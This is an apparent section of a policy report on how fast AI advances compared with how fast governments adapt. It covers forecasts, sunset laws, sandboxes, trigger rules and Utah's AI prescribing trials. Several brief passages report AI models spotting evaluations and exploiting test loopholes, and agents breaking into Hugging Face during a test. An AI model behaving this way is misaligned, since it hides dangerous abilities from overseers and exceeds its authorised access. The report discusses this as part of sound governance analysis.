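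Personalities matter more in the United States than in the EU because a president can make or undo federal policy with one signature. Sacks had left his post by the time Trump changed course, so new advisers may have mattered as much as new evidence. Newsom's two decisions on similar bills could reflect his experts' advice, his ambitions or both. Researchers would need private records to separate these motives, and even those might not be enough.

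The next Congress will be a limited test of how much elections matter, because the majority will change while the president stays the same. If Congress sends him a strong bill within months, the old majority was probably the main obstacle. If the bill stalls even though Democrats control the agenda, lobbying or disagreement within the party becomes a more likely explanation. But if another serious incident happens in the meantime, it will again be impossible to separate its effect from the election's.

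## Expert judgement on whether AI will outrun government

No past technology shock changed a whole economy within a few years, so historical and statistical evidence can't settle how governments would cope with transformative AI. Researchers therefore also rely on arguments and forecasts. They disagree about how soon AI will change daily life, whether hurried laws do more harm than late ones, and whether governments will still have reason to serve their citizens.

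### A century of change in ten years

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse expect governments to fall badly behind. Their argument, in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), has four steps:

- Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The amount of AI work available for research grows about 25-fold a year, because models become more efficient and developers buy more hardware.
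- Within ten or twenty years, AI will probably be able to do almost all the thinking that research requires.
- Total research effort will then grow far faster than it ever has, and technology will advance faster too.
- Political institutions won't speed up to match. People need time to understand and negotiate, and elections follow fixed timetables.

Research effort would have to grow about 600-fold in a decade to produce a century's worth of progress in that time. The increase must be much more than tenfold because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, where training runs stop getting bigger and AI does not accelerate its own development, research effort grows ten-million-fold.

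The margin is so large that the exact growth rates matter less than whether thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. A drug trial takes years no matter how many AI systems design it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance enough to offset slower fields. Average progress may then still be fast, but governments need to know which fields will advance, because a century of progress in pure mathematics would give them much less to regulate than a century of progress in weapons.

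If technology moved ten times faster, the 39 months the EU took to pass its AI Act would contain more than 32 years of change at the old pace. At that speed, a government elected in 1925 for a four-year term would have faced the atomic bomb, the contraceptive pill and the first communications satellites before the next election.

MacAskill and Moorhouse support the step about institutions mostly with thought experiments like this. The pandemic is partial evidence against that step, since democracies closed schools and borders within weeks once they saw the danger and had the legal powers. AI advisers might also help governments decide faster. Forethought accepts this, but expects procurement rules, privacy concerns and politicians' preference for loyal advisers to delay their use.

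MacAskill and Moorhouse dispute the more optimistic view that governments can leave these problems to superintelligent AI, as long as it does what people want. They argue that some decisions will come too early for that. For example, a small group could use a less advanced system to seize power. Some agreements are also possible only before superintelligence arrives. Two rival countries might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the future's wealth to a one-in-five chance of all of it, but the winner would have no reason to offer that deal after the race.

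### Whether AI research can speed itself up

The most extreme forecasts assume that AI will improve the methods used to build AI, which will produce better AI, and so on. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when this loop would keep accelerating without any more researchers or computers. The condition is

*a* + *bc* > 1

A 1 per cent gain in the efficiency of training methods directly changes the pace of further improvement by *a* per cent and raises AI's abilities by *b* per cent. A 1 per cent rise in those abilities raises that pace by *c* per cent.

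Suppose *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5. The total is 0.8, so progress gradually slows unless companies keep adding people and hardware. If better coding agents raise *c* to 1, the total becomes 1.2 and progress speeds up by itself, until something else runs short.

Cunningham and colleagues applied this to real data using an index of AI ability from Epoch AI, a research group. They calculated that the loop sustains itself if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain per point since the launch of coding agents is 9 per cent, and it has been increasing.

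This result is compatible with the compressed-century argument, whose conservative scenario leaves the loop out, but it makes a sudden explosion less likely for now. Governments would struggle to notice if the loop became strong enough to cause one, because AI companies hold the best evidence, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces. Cunningham and colleagues list measures that companies could publish without revealing much.

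They also warn that AI might improve quickly at narrow research tasks without becoming equally useful elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, already see such a gap. AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, but when they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

### Two official scientific assessments

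The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), drew on more than 100 experts and on advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes three plausible paths to 2030, in which AI progress slows or stops, continues at its present rate, or accelerates dramatically, and it does not give a single forecast.

The report does give governments reason to expect trouble noticing dangers. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so developers could release a model without detecting a dangerous ability. Most of the industry's safety measures were still voluntary.

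The United Nations General Assembly created another body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its forty members are supposed to publish a yearly summary that informs policy without recommending specific policies. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their report to risks from the most advanced systems, partly because the UN panel and others cover wider subjects such as human rights and privacy.

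Neither body has the job of telling governments what to do, which helps countries with different politics accept the same evidence. But a yearly report on AI goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete programming tasks about half an hour long. On what seems to be the same measure, the length passed three hours that April.

### Adoption as the speed limit

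Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's social effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity, which also changed the world. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and using those products, and argue that invention can be very fast without the other two speeding up.

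People and organisations have to change their habits before a technology has much effect. American factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to rearrange whole buildings around production lines and retrain their workers. Where mistakes are dangerous, developers also have to gather experience slowly, as with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades.

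Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that most risks come from using AI rather than developing it. If so, slow adoption gives governments time. They recommend using that time to build resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering from it. Examples include systems for reporting incidents, protection for whistleblowers, more technical staff in government and better defences for likely targets.

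They accept that regulators may sometimes fail. When a self-driving car hits someone, the cause is usually clear, and one company, Cruise, fell behind after losing its licence. The effects of social media were much harder to trace to a product, and regulators acted slowly. They could be just as slow to act on a gradual harm from AI, even if adoption took thirty years.

They also exclude military AI from the argument. This is a serious gap, since armies may accept risks that hospitals and banks would not.

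### What has happened to the argument since

The number of people using AI has grown much faster than the depth of their use. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people used leading systems every week by early 2026, and people had taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer. But at the end of 2025, people used AI for only about 5.7 per cent of work tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, which is a lot for such young products but less than a thousandth of the world's output.

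These figures support the idea of a delay, though perhaps not one of decades. If the share of tasks doubled every two years, it would reach half of all work in 2032, within two four-year terms. This illustrates how quickly the delay could shrink, but it is not a forecast, because adoption usually slows as it spreads to harder tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, because chance limits how well anyone can do. In the spring of 2025, a team of professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI systems by 20 points a question. By the summer of 2026, the lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The four best individual forecasters were still human. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a tie if both teams are close to the limit on forecasting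 accuracy, but they will be wrong if AI moves clearly ahead.

The security incidents of 2026 are harder to reconcile with the argument. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test that involved no customers, so that risk came from development. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed governments before most people could use it. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted that AI would affect jobs slowly, but in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) he questioned whether AI was a normal technology in other ways. He thought its unforeseen dangers justified extraordinary government action.

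Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They agreed that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, but argued that restricting a dangerous model gains only a few months, because freely downloadable models soon catch up. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years, and defenders have coped because they had the same tools. Narayanan and Kapoor now want similar help for hospitals, schools and power grids.

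A few months is very little time for a legislature, as Congress showed after the Hugging Face break-in. Resilience needs laws, money and cooperation between agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the American state has been "hobbled by decades of accumulating veto points". By November 2026, Kapoor and his colleagues were writing that institutions need serious reform. They still think organisations will adopt AI slowly, but they no longer sound confident that governments will use that time well.

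### The case against hurried law

Some legal scholars worry more about governments acting too soon. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference on internet law that legislators make the most mistakes when technology is moving fastest. He thought lawyers should improve the general rules on property and contracts, which would work for the internet and for whatever followed it.

General law can adapt well. In 1916 New York's highest court held Buick responsible for injuries to a driver whose wheel had collapsed, although he had bought the car from a dealer. The judges relied on older cases, including one about mislabelled poison, and did not need a specific law on cars.

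Detailed rules can become outdated, and a hasty law on AI could stay on the books for decades. In 1986, when storing data was expensive, Congress let American police obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant because it assumed people had abandoned them. A federal appeals court ruled this unconstitutional in 2010, but the wording was still in the statute more than a decade later.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state can legitimately restrict what people build or publish only if most reasonable people could accept its justification. They are most suspicious of measures that respond to harms nobody has yet shown, restrict companies for what other people might do, and bypass the legislature. One of their examples is the American government's attempt to control encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts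 and later governments undid most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

General law's main weakness is that it usually acts after someone is hurt. The injured driver had to find a defendant, prove a fault and wait years for the decision. A lawsuit can work when the error is reversible and money can compensate the victim, but it does nothing to stop the release of a model that lets strangers make a weapon. A court also cannot require regular safety reports from companies that are not part of a case before it.

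The argument also does not cover every new law. According to a sympathetic commentary in the online law review Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor's case against acting on distant catastrophes leaves room for laws on harms that exist now, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

Another problem with waiting for a careful law is that the government may act in the meantime. In the United States, presidents used executive orders and private arrangements with companies when there was no law, and outsiders had even less chance to examine these than a hurried bill. Where the executive can act alone, slow legislation may therefore lead to more hasty policy.

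### When a state no longer needs its citizens

All these positions assume that governments want to correct their mistakes. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors question this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They start from the premise that states serve their people partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fill armies. A government that neglects its citizens therefore becomes poorer and weaker, and may eventually be unable to rely on its own police.

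AI could remove this dependence even if no AI system rebelled. If machines did most of the work, a state could raise its money from a few companies and automate much of its administration and policing. Elections might continue, but strikes, tax revolts and mass resignations would lose their force. A country that kept people in slower or more expensive roles could fall behind its rivals, so competition would discourage holding back. Companies that depended on AI would lobby for rules that suited them, and the public might get most of its news and advice from the same systems.

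A faster legislature would not help, because it could respond just as quickly to the wrong interests. Electoral turnover might not help much either, since each new government would face the same incentives as the last.

Governments funded by oil provide a rough comparison, because they also need little tax from citizens. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a government depends less on taxpayers. But Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, while the argument about AI concerns governments that stop needing people for taxes and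 for all of these roles at once.

Pensioners are another reason for doubt. Most no longer work, yet governments in rich democracies compete for their support because they vote. Kulveit and his co-authors could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day and would defend them.

Much also depends on whether human work becomes unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into supervising AI and deciding what it should do, as factory workers moved from manual labour to running machines. The two views imply different paths for public finances. In 2024, individual income and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, most of it from work. A long fall in that share would be an early sign that Kulveit and his co-authors are right, and governments could watch for it while workers still have the power to object.

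### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasts have an advantage over arguments because people can check them later. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared eighteen months of AI progress with what various groups had expected.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
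| Length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
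| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | None so far |

Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

The last row of the table matters most for governments. Forecasters underestimated the technology but correctly predicted that the wider economy would change slowly. So far, this fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account better than the idea of a compressed century, though eighteen months is too short to decide between them.

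Todd's collection is also selective, since he chose which forecasts to score and had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found a better record over a single year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The worst miss was on a test of hacking, the ability that surprised American officials in 2026, where forecasters were 20 points too low. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were.

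Todd attributes part of his own error to the way test scores grow. A score that rises from 2 to 4 per cent has doubled, just like one that rises from 10 to 20 per cent, but the smaller rise looks trivial. People who count percentage points therefore notice fast progress late. Officials who watch test scores could make the same mistake.

### Forecasts about policy

Forecasts about governments, by contrast, seem too optimistic. The researchers and practitioners who predicted which tested messages American cities would adopt greatly underestimated inertia, and the EU has had to postpone its main rules for high-risk AI by 16 months. These are only two cases, but if people generally expect too little of AI and too much of organisations, the gap between AI and government will be wider than either set of forecasts suggests.

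Political experts also have a poor record of forecasting in general. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 of them over roughly twenty years. In 2005 he reported that the experts had, on average, done little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends.

Governments mostly need conditional forecasts, which are harder than ordinary ones. For example, they want to know how much a licensing law would reduce accidents, which requires comparing the future with the law to the future without it. Only one of these futures will happen, so nobody can fully score the forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unknown whether they can handle conditional questions.

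Estimates of the chance of catastrophe are even weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that insurers can price the risk of a car accident because they have records of millions of accidents, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Individual estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more, and averaging them does not make up for the lack of evidence.

Even so, a government can sometimes act without knowing which expert is right. Suppose a developer expects its models to be able to run a new kind of fraud within six months. If the past is a guide, the ability will arrive in six to eighteen months. In the imagined telephone fraud, the government took 31 months to reduce the losses after discovering the problem. At that speed it would be at least a year late even if the ability took eighteen months to arrive, so it should begin work at once. A more accurate forecast would make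 no difference until the government could respond in less than eighteen months.

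## Tests of rules and bodies designed to adjust quickly

A government can respond faster if it does part of the work before it knows exactly what will go wrong. A legislature can set a date for reconsidering a law, let an agency change the details, or decide in advance what will happen when an indicator crosses a set threshold. Governments have tried all of these, mostly in areas other than AI, but researchers have seldom checked whether policy improved as a result.

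### Laws that expire

A sunset clause, which makes a law lapse unless the legislature renews it, is stronger than a review clause, which only requires officials to examine the law. Both can shorten the deciding stage of the policy lag, because they put a law back on the agenda even without a scandal. A sunset clause can also speed up the original vote. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022), a British body that supports parliaments abroad, notes that such clauses are common in controversial laws passed quickly in a crisis, because they reassure critics that the law will be reconsidered.

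Reviewing a law when it is due to expire may not change much. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, with an expiry date at the end of 2005 for sixteen of its surveillance powers. In March 2006, after two short extensions, it made fourteen of them permanent. One of the other two was the power to demand business records. Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the government was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended the bulk collection when the power came up for renewal in 2015. The expiry date gave reformers a deadline, but they relied on a leak for their evidence. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen, who used the laws passed after the attacks as a case study, warned that temporary legislation has a "potential political dark side" but recommended it as the normal choice in certain fields.

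American states began putting expiry dates on whole agencies in the 1970s. According to the Archbridge Institute's *The economic effects of sunset laws*, the first reviews probably eliminated agencies of little value, after which the surviving agencies learned how to pass and reviews became routine. Some states put expiry dates on individual rules instead, and the Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?* describes a study covering 1963 to 2022 that treats the two kinds separately. The distinction matters for AI because an expiry date that threatens a whole agency, rather than a single rule, may drive away the engineers who would have to write a better rule.

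British departments often fail to hold the reviews at all. The law generally requires them to review a regulation with significant effects within five years. Fewer than 40 per cent of regulations get a review in time, according to *Defra improves performance on post implementation reviews but other departments lag* (2025) from the Regulatory Policy Committee, the government's own watchdog on regulation. In May 2026 the committee's *Progress stalls on post implementation reviews* (2026) reported that the science and technology department, which runs the AI Security Institute, had missed its deadline for clearing the backlog and still had four reviews outstanding. Even when a review is finished, officials too often fail to act on its findings, according to the committee's *From review to reform* (2026). Five years would also be a long wait for a review of an AI regulation, because at METR's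 current estimate the time horizon of AI agents would double about fourteen times before the first review was due.

A sunset clause also changes who can block a reform. In the earlier example with four veto players, AI had weakened a rule to the equivalent of 5 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the four could agree on nothing stricter than 15. If the rule were about to expire, the alternative to a deal would be 0, or no regulation. The president, whose ideal is 10, would then accept anything up to 20, as would the others. But a president whose ideal was 0 would let the rule lapse, even though the other three wanted to strengthen it.

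### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox can shorten the noticing stage, because the regulator sees a product before most customers do. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one for financial technology firms. Each firm gets a case officer and tests its product on a limited number of customers for six months. By mid-2019 the authority had accepted 118 of 375 applicants. More than 50 countries have since copied the idea.

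*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compared firms that entered a sandbox in five groups, about six months apart. In the two years after entering, firms raised 15 per cent more capital than firms that would enter later. The gain was larger for small and young firms, and smaller where the chief executive already had a background in financial law, which suggests that the case officers' advice was useful. About 75 per cent of sandbox firms were still operating at the end of the study, compared with 60 per cent of similar firms outside the sandbox.

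The authority chose firms that it thought had a genuine innovation, so some of this gap may come from selection. Suppose, for example, that half of all firms are strong, with an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and half are weak, with a 40 per cent chance. On average, 60 per cent survive. If the sandbox admits seven strong firms for every weak one, 75 per cent of its firms will survive even if it does nothing for them. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that entry was not random. They matched firms on observable characteristics, but the quality of a firm's idea is hard to observe. They could not compare firms that barely got in with firms that barely missed, because the authority does not publish the names of those it rejects.

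Their results also concern the firms' success. It was too early to measure effects on consumers, and the study did not examine whether the regulator wrote better rules because of what it saw. The most widely copied experiment in flexible regulation therefore provides almost no evidence on policy learning.

### Letting experts set the details

Delegation shortens the deciding stage, since an agency can change a number without a vote in the legislature. Britain delegated interest rate decisions to the Bank of England in 1997. The government sets the inflation target, and a committee of the Bank, which now meets eight times a year, sets the rate. In Peter Hall's terms, politicians kept control of the goal and delegated a setting. The EU, by contrast, needed a new law to change the dates in its AI Act.

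Delegation to experts is easier to supervise when everyone can see whether they are succeeding. British inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022 against a target of 2 per cent, and the Bank of England had to explain why. AI safety has no comparable measure, so legislators would find it harder to know when a regulator was failing.

Agencies can also be slower than legislatures. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the federal workplace safety agency had taken more than seven years, on average, to write a standard. Kornbluh suggests firm deadlines, with default rules that take effect automatically if an agency misses them. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it barred companies from burying untreated waste after set dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had issued treatment standards. If the default rule is lenient, companies gain by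 slowing the agency down. If it is very strict, they will want the agency to finish, but a delay could stop harmless products.

The democratic objection to expert bodies is that voters cannot remove the experts. In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow proposes that elected representatives set broad limits and that standing expert bodies decide within them, subject to audit. But the line between a technical decision and a political one is often unclear. For example, whether a model is accurate enough to screen job applicants depends partly on how many unfair rejections people will accept. When private standards bodies answer such questions, the companies that can spare engineers for the meetings have the most influence. These bodies are not always quick either, as Europe's record shows.

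American agencies have also become less independent. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court now lets the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reading of the law. A new president could therefore replace the officials who set AI thresholds, and companies could more easily challenge those officials' decisions in court.

### Rules that change by themselves

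A trigger rule states in advance that a policy will tighten or loosen when some measure crosses a threshold. It can nearly eliminate the deciding stage. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the United States send money to households automatically in a recession. Payments would start when the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. A government worried about AI could use a similar trigger to lengthen unemployment benefits, without having to agree on whether AI caused the unemployment.

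Triggers can go off at the wrong time. Sahm's indicator had identified past American recessions early and reliably, but it crossed its threshold in July 2024 and no recession followed. Part of the rise in unemployment came from more people looking for work. Acting on that false alarm would have cost some money, but a false alarm that shut down hospitals' AI systems could kill people. Companies can also adjust their behaviour to stay just below a threshold, and a trigger cannot respond to a danger that nobody thought to measure.

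A policy with a single threshold switches on and off repeatedly when the measure hovers around that threshold. Designers can avoid this by using two thresholds. For example, a regulator might require approval for every use of a system once its error rate exceeds 2 per cent, and remove the requirement only when the rate has stayed below 1 per cent for three months. The policy then changes less often, but it stays strict for longer than necessary after a problem has gone.

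### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah combines all these methods in its trials of medical AI. Each trial is a sandbox with an expiry date, and the legislature has delegated the decision to the officials who run it. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can adjust how a rule applies to one company for up to 12 months, and can extend this at most twice, by a year each time. The regulator of the profession concerned must also agree.

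On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a start-up, began a one-year trial in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Patients pay $4.99 a month and upload photographs of their faces. The system may choose only from a short list of creams and gels, and it must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review.

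| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | When they could catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy | Before treatment |
| 2 | Up to the 500th | Review decisions afterwards, once a week | Within about a week |
| 3 | All later patients | Check a monthly sample of at least 10 per cent | Perhaps months later, or never |

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. To advance, the system must agree with physicians at least 95 per cent of the time and must not have missed any "hard stops", meaning cases it should have refused. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the trial then returns to full review. This last condition is a well-chosen trigger rule because it tightens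 oversight at once while officials investigate.

The 95 per cent test is reasonable but needs a large enough sample. If physicians agree with the system in exactly 95 of the first 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89 to 98 per cent. With 100 cases, a system with a true rate of 90 per cent would pass by luck about 6 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 97 per cent would fail about 8 per cent of the time. The state refers to evidence from "hundreds of cases", so 100 patients may be too few unless many of them need several prescriptions.

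The test also has to define agreement. In Utah's earlier trial, a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first physician agreed with the AI's decision to renew in 91 per cent of cases, and that either the first or a second physician agreed in 97 per cent. Doctronic would fail Nolla's test on the first definition and pass on the second. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, adds that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. If two good physicians agree only 91 per cent of the time, a system could fail a 95 per cent test while being as good as either of them. A fairer test would have physicians decide some cases without seeing the AI's answer, then compare their agreement with the AI to their agreement with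 one another.

The hard stops need separate evidence. Suppose only 10 of the first 100 patients should have been refused, and the system refused them all. Ten cases are too few to rule out that it misses as many as one in four such patients. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent, the state would need about 300 cases with no mistakes. Officials could run that many quickly by sending the system invented patients, such as a pregnant woman who mentions the pregnancy only in passing. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). Those tests would be more persuasive if someone outside the company had chosen the cases.

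Before the third stage, the state also needs to know how patients fared. Acne creams usually take two or three months to work, and 500 patients could sign up much faster, so the company might meet every numerical condition before anyone knew whether the treatments had helped. Waiting three months after the 500th patient would slow the trial, but existing patients could continue treatment in the meantime.

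Physicians will notice problems later if they check only a sample of prescriptions. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, one in 200 is seriously wrong, and physicians check a tenth of them. They would have about a 39 per cent chance of seeing an error in a given month. On average they would take two and a half months to find the first one, and by then about a dozen patients would have received a seriously wrong prescription. Checking more of the riskiest kinds of prescription would shorten this delay without adding much work.

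This evidence applies only to the version of the system that physicians tested. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had judged 31 per cent of its referrals to them overcautious. That change may be sensible, but the existing agreement figures would not fully apply to the new version. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that companies may change such tools substantially without facing the scrutiny they met at the start. A reasonable rule would require each major new version to be tested on the old cases and then to go briefly through the first stage again.

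### What Utah has learned so far

Utah has moved more slowly than the idea of a fast-moving trial suggests, to its credit. Seven months after Doctronic's trial began, it was still in its first phase, and the state had tightened the conditions for leaving that phase. The company now needs 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total, and the state has removed two drugs from its list. A legislature would have needed a bill to make these changes.

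Delegation also caused the trial's worst dispute. The state's medical licensing board learned of the agreement with Doctronic only after the system was running, and in April 2026 eleven of its fourteen members asked the state to suspend it. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that a physician was still approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. Officials have since set up a joint working group with the board. They might have avoided the dispute by asking the board first, though this would have delayed the trial by a few weeks.

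Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, objects that companies define their own benchmarks and study performance only after release. Utah answers that every benchmark needs its approval and that it publishes the agreements, though much of the early data came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since ordered an independent review. Capacity is a harder problem, because each proposal needs specialists to read it, set limits and check monthly reports, and officials told the medical board that they had about 40 new ones to assess.

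Staged permission works only when the first mistakes are tolerable. A bad acne cream, for example, causes a rash, and the patient can stop using it. The office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. By that standard, it could not test the public release of a dangerous model in this way, because anyone could copy the model and the office could not limit the first stage to 100 users.

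### Noticing sooner

A standing technical body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, mainly shortens the noticing stage. Its staff have their own tests, computers and security clearances, so they can examine a new model within weeks instead of waiting for users to report harm. In December 2025 the institute reported that models could complete about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. It had also tested the first model able to do some tasks that usually require ten years' experience.

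Ministers had this information but ended the year without introducing the binding rules they had promised. An institute can tell ministers that models are getting better at hacking, but it cannot settle who should pay for better defences, find time in Parliament or make an unwilling ally accept new rules. In the imagined telephone fraud, cutting the noticing stage from nine months to one would still leave a total lag of 32 months, down from 40.

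A legal duty to respond to warnings can help a little. Britain's Climate Change Committee publishes a yearly progress report, which the government must answer by law. Ministers do answer, but in July 2024 the committee still found credible plans for only about a third of the emission cuts needed by 2030. Early warning does more when it is tied to an existing power to act. If the institute's tests could trigger a temporary delay in release, a worrying result would lead directly to action. That arrangement would require legal safeguards and a right of appeal, and developers might share less with the institute than they do now.

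### Using AI to make policy

Governments also hope that AI will speed up their own work. In 2025 the British government reported that a tool called Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. This saves a lot of time on a task that can occupy a team for weeks. But if the imagined government took fourteen months to decide on its fraud law and spent six weeks of that reading responses, cutting the reading to two days would still leave the decision taking more than twelve months.

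Summaries of public comments can leave out the most important points. In *Democracy's Compression Problem*, published by Reboot Democracy, Beth Simone Noveck argues that each summary determines what officials see, and that they should be able to trace every conclusion back to the original comments. If only one of 50,000 respondents, an engineer, points out that a proposed duty is impossible, a tool that ranks themes by frequency would put that comment last. Fake responses are another danger. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on an American internet rule in 2017 were fake, and AI now makes such comments easier to write and harder to recognise.

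AI can already draft laws, but drafting was rarely the slowest part of lawmaking. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters, and its sponsor revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The United Arab Emirates said in 2025 that it expected AI to make lawmaking 70 per cent faster. But the EU spent most of its 39 months on the AI Act getting governments and parties to agree, and a faster draft would not have settled their disagreements.

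The Pentagon has gone furthest in prioritizing speed. Enow describes a January 2026 directive that requires the department to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. This shortens the implementing stage for the government's own use of AI. A model that took 18 months to buy would be far behind the latest ones before anyone in the department could use it.

However, thirty days leaves little time to find out how a new model fails. Utah spent more than seven months checking whether an AI system could renew prescriptions that a doctor had already written. Access to models before release could give the Pentagon more time, and Enow points out that existing law and congressional oversight still apply. But a deadline that starts with every release rewards officials for deploying on time, and they may find it hard to justify waiting until they understand a model better.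 Nobody has published results showing whether the rule has made the armed forces more effective or caused accidents.

### Citizens' assemblies

An assembly of randomly chosen citizens can shorten the deciding stage when politicians are stuck or afraid to act. People in Ireland had argued about the country's constitutional ban on abortion since 1983. An assembly of 99 citizens began discussing it in November 2016 and recommended change the following April. Voters removed the ban in May 2018, and a new law took effect in January 2019, 26 months after the discussions began.

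Taiwan was faster on a problem much closer to AI. In March 2024 its digital ministry brought together about 450 citizens online to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used faked videos of celebrities. That July the legislature passed a law requiring platforms to verify their advertisers' identities. The ministry already wanted to act, so the assembly may have done little to speed up the law, though it probably made the law easier to defend.

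These are successes that people remember. Geoff Mulgan and Alex Fischer collected more than 50 democratic innovations from over 25 countries for Demos' *Work in Progress* (2026), but a collection of examples cannot show how often assemblies change policy. Assemblies, like technical institutes, depend on politicians to act. In France, President Macron promised to pass on nearly all of the 149 proposals from a citizens' climate convention unchanged, but his government then weakened or dropped many of them.

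### Compared with more frequent elections

More frequent elections would also give a country more chances to correct its policies, but each correction could be much larger and based less on evidence.

| Method | How soon it can correct an error | What one decision can change | Main source of volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated thresholds | Weeks or months | One setting, within legal limits | New leaders at the agency |
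| Trigger rule | As soon as the data arrive | A change agreed in advance | False alarms |
| Staged permission | Days | One company's permission | Changing conditions partway through |
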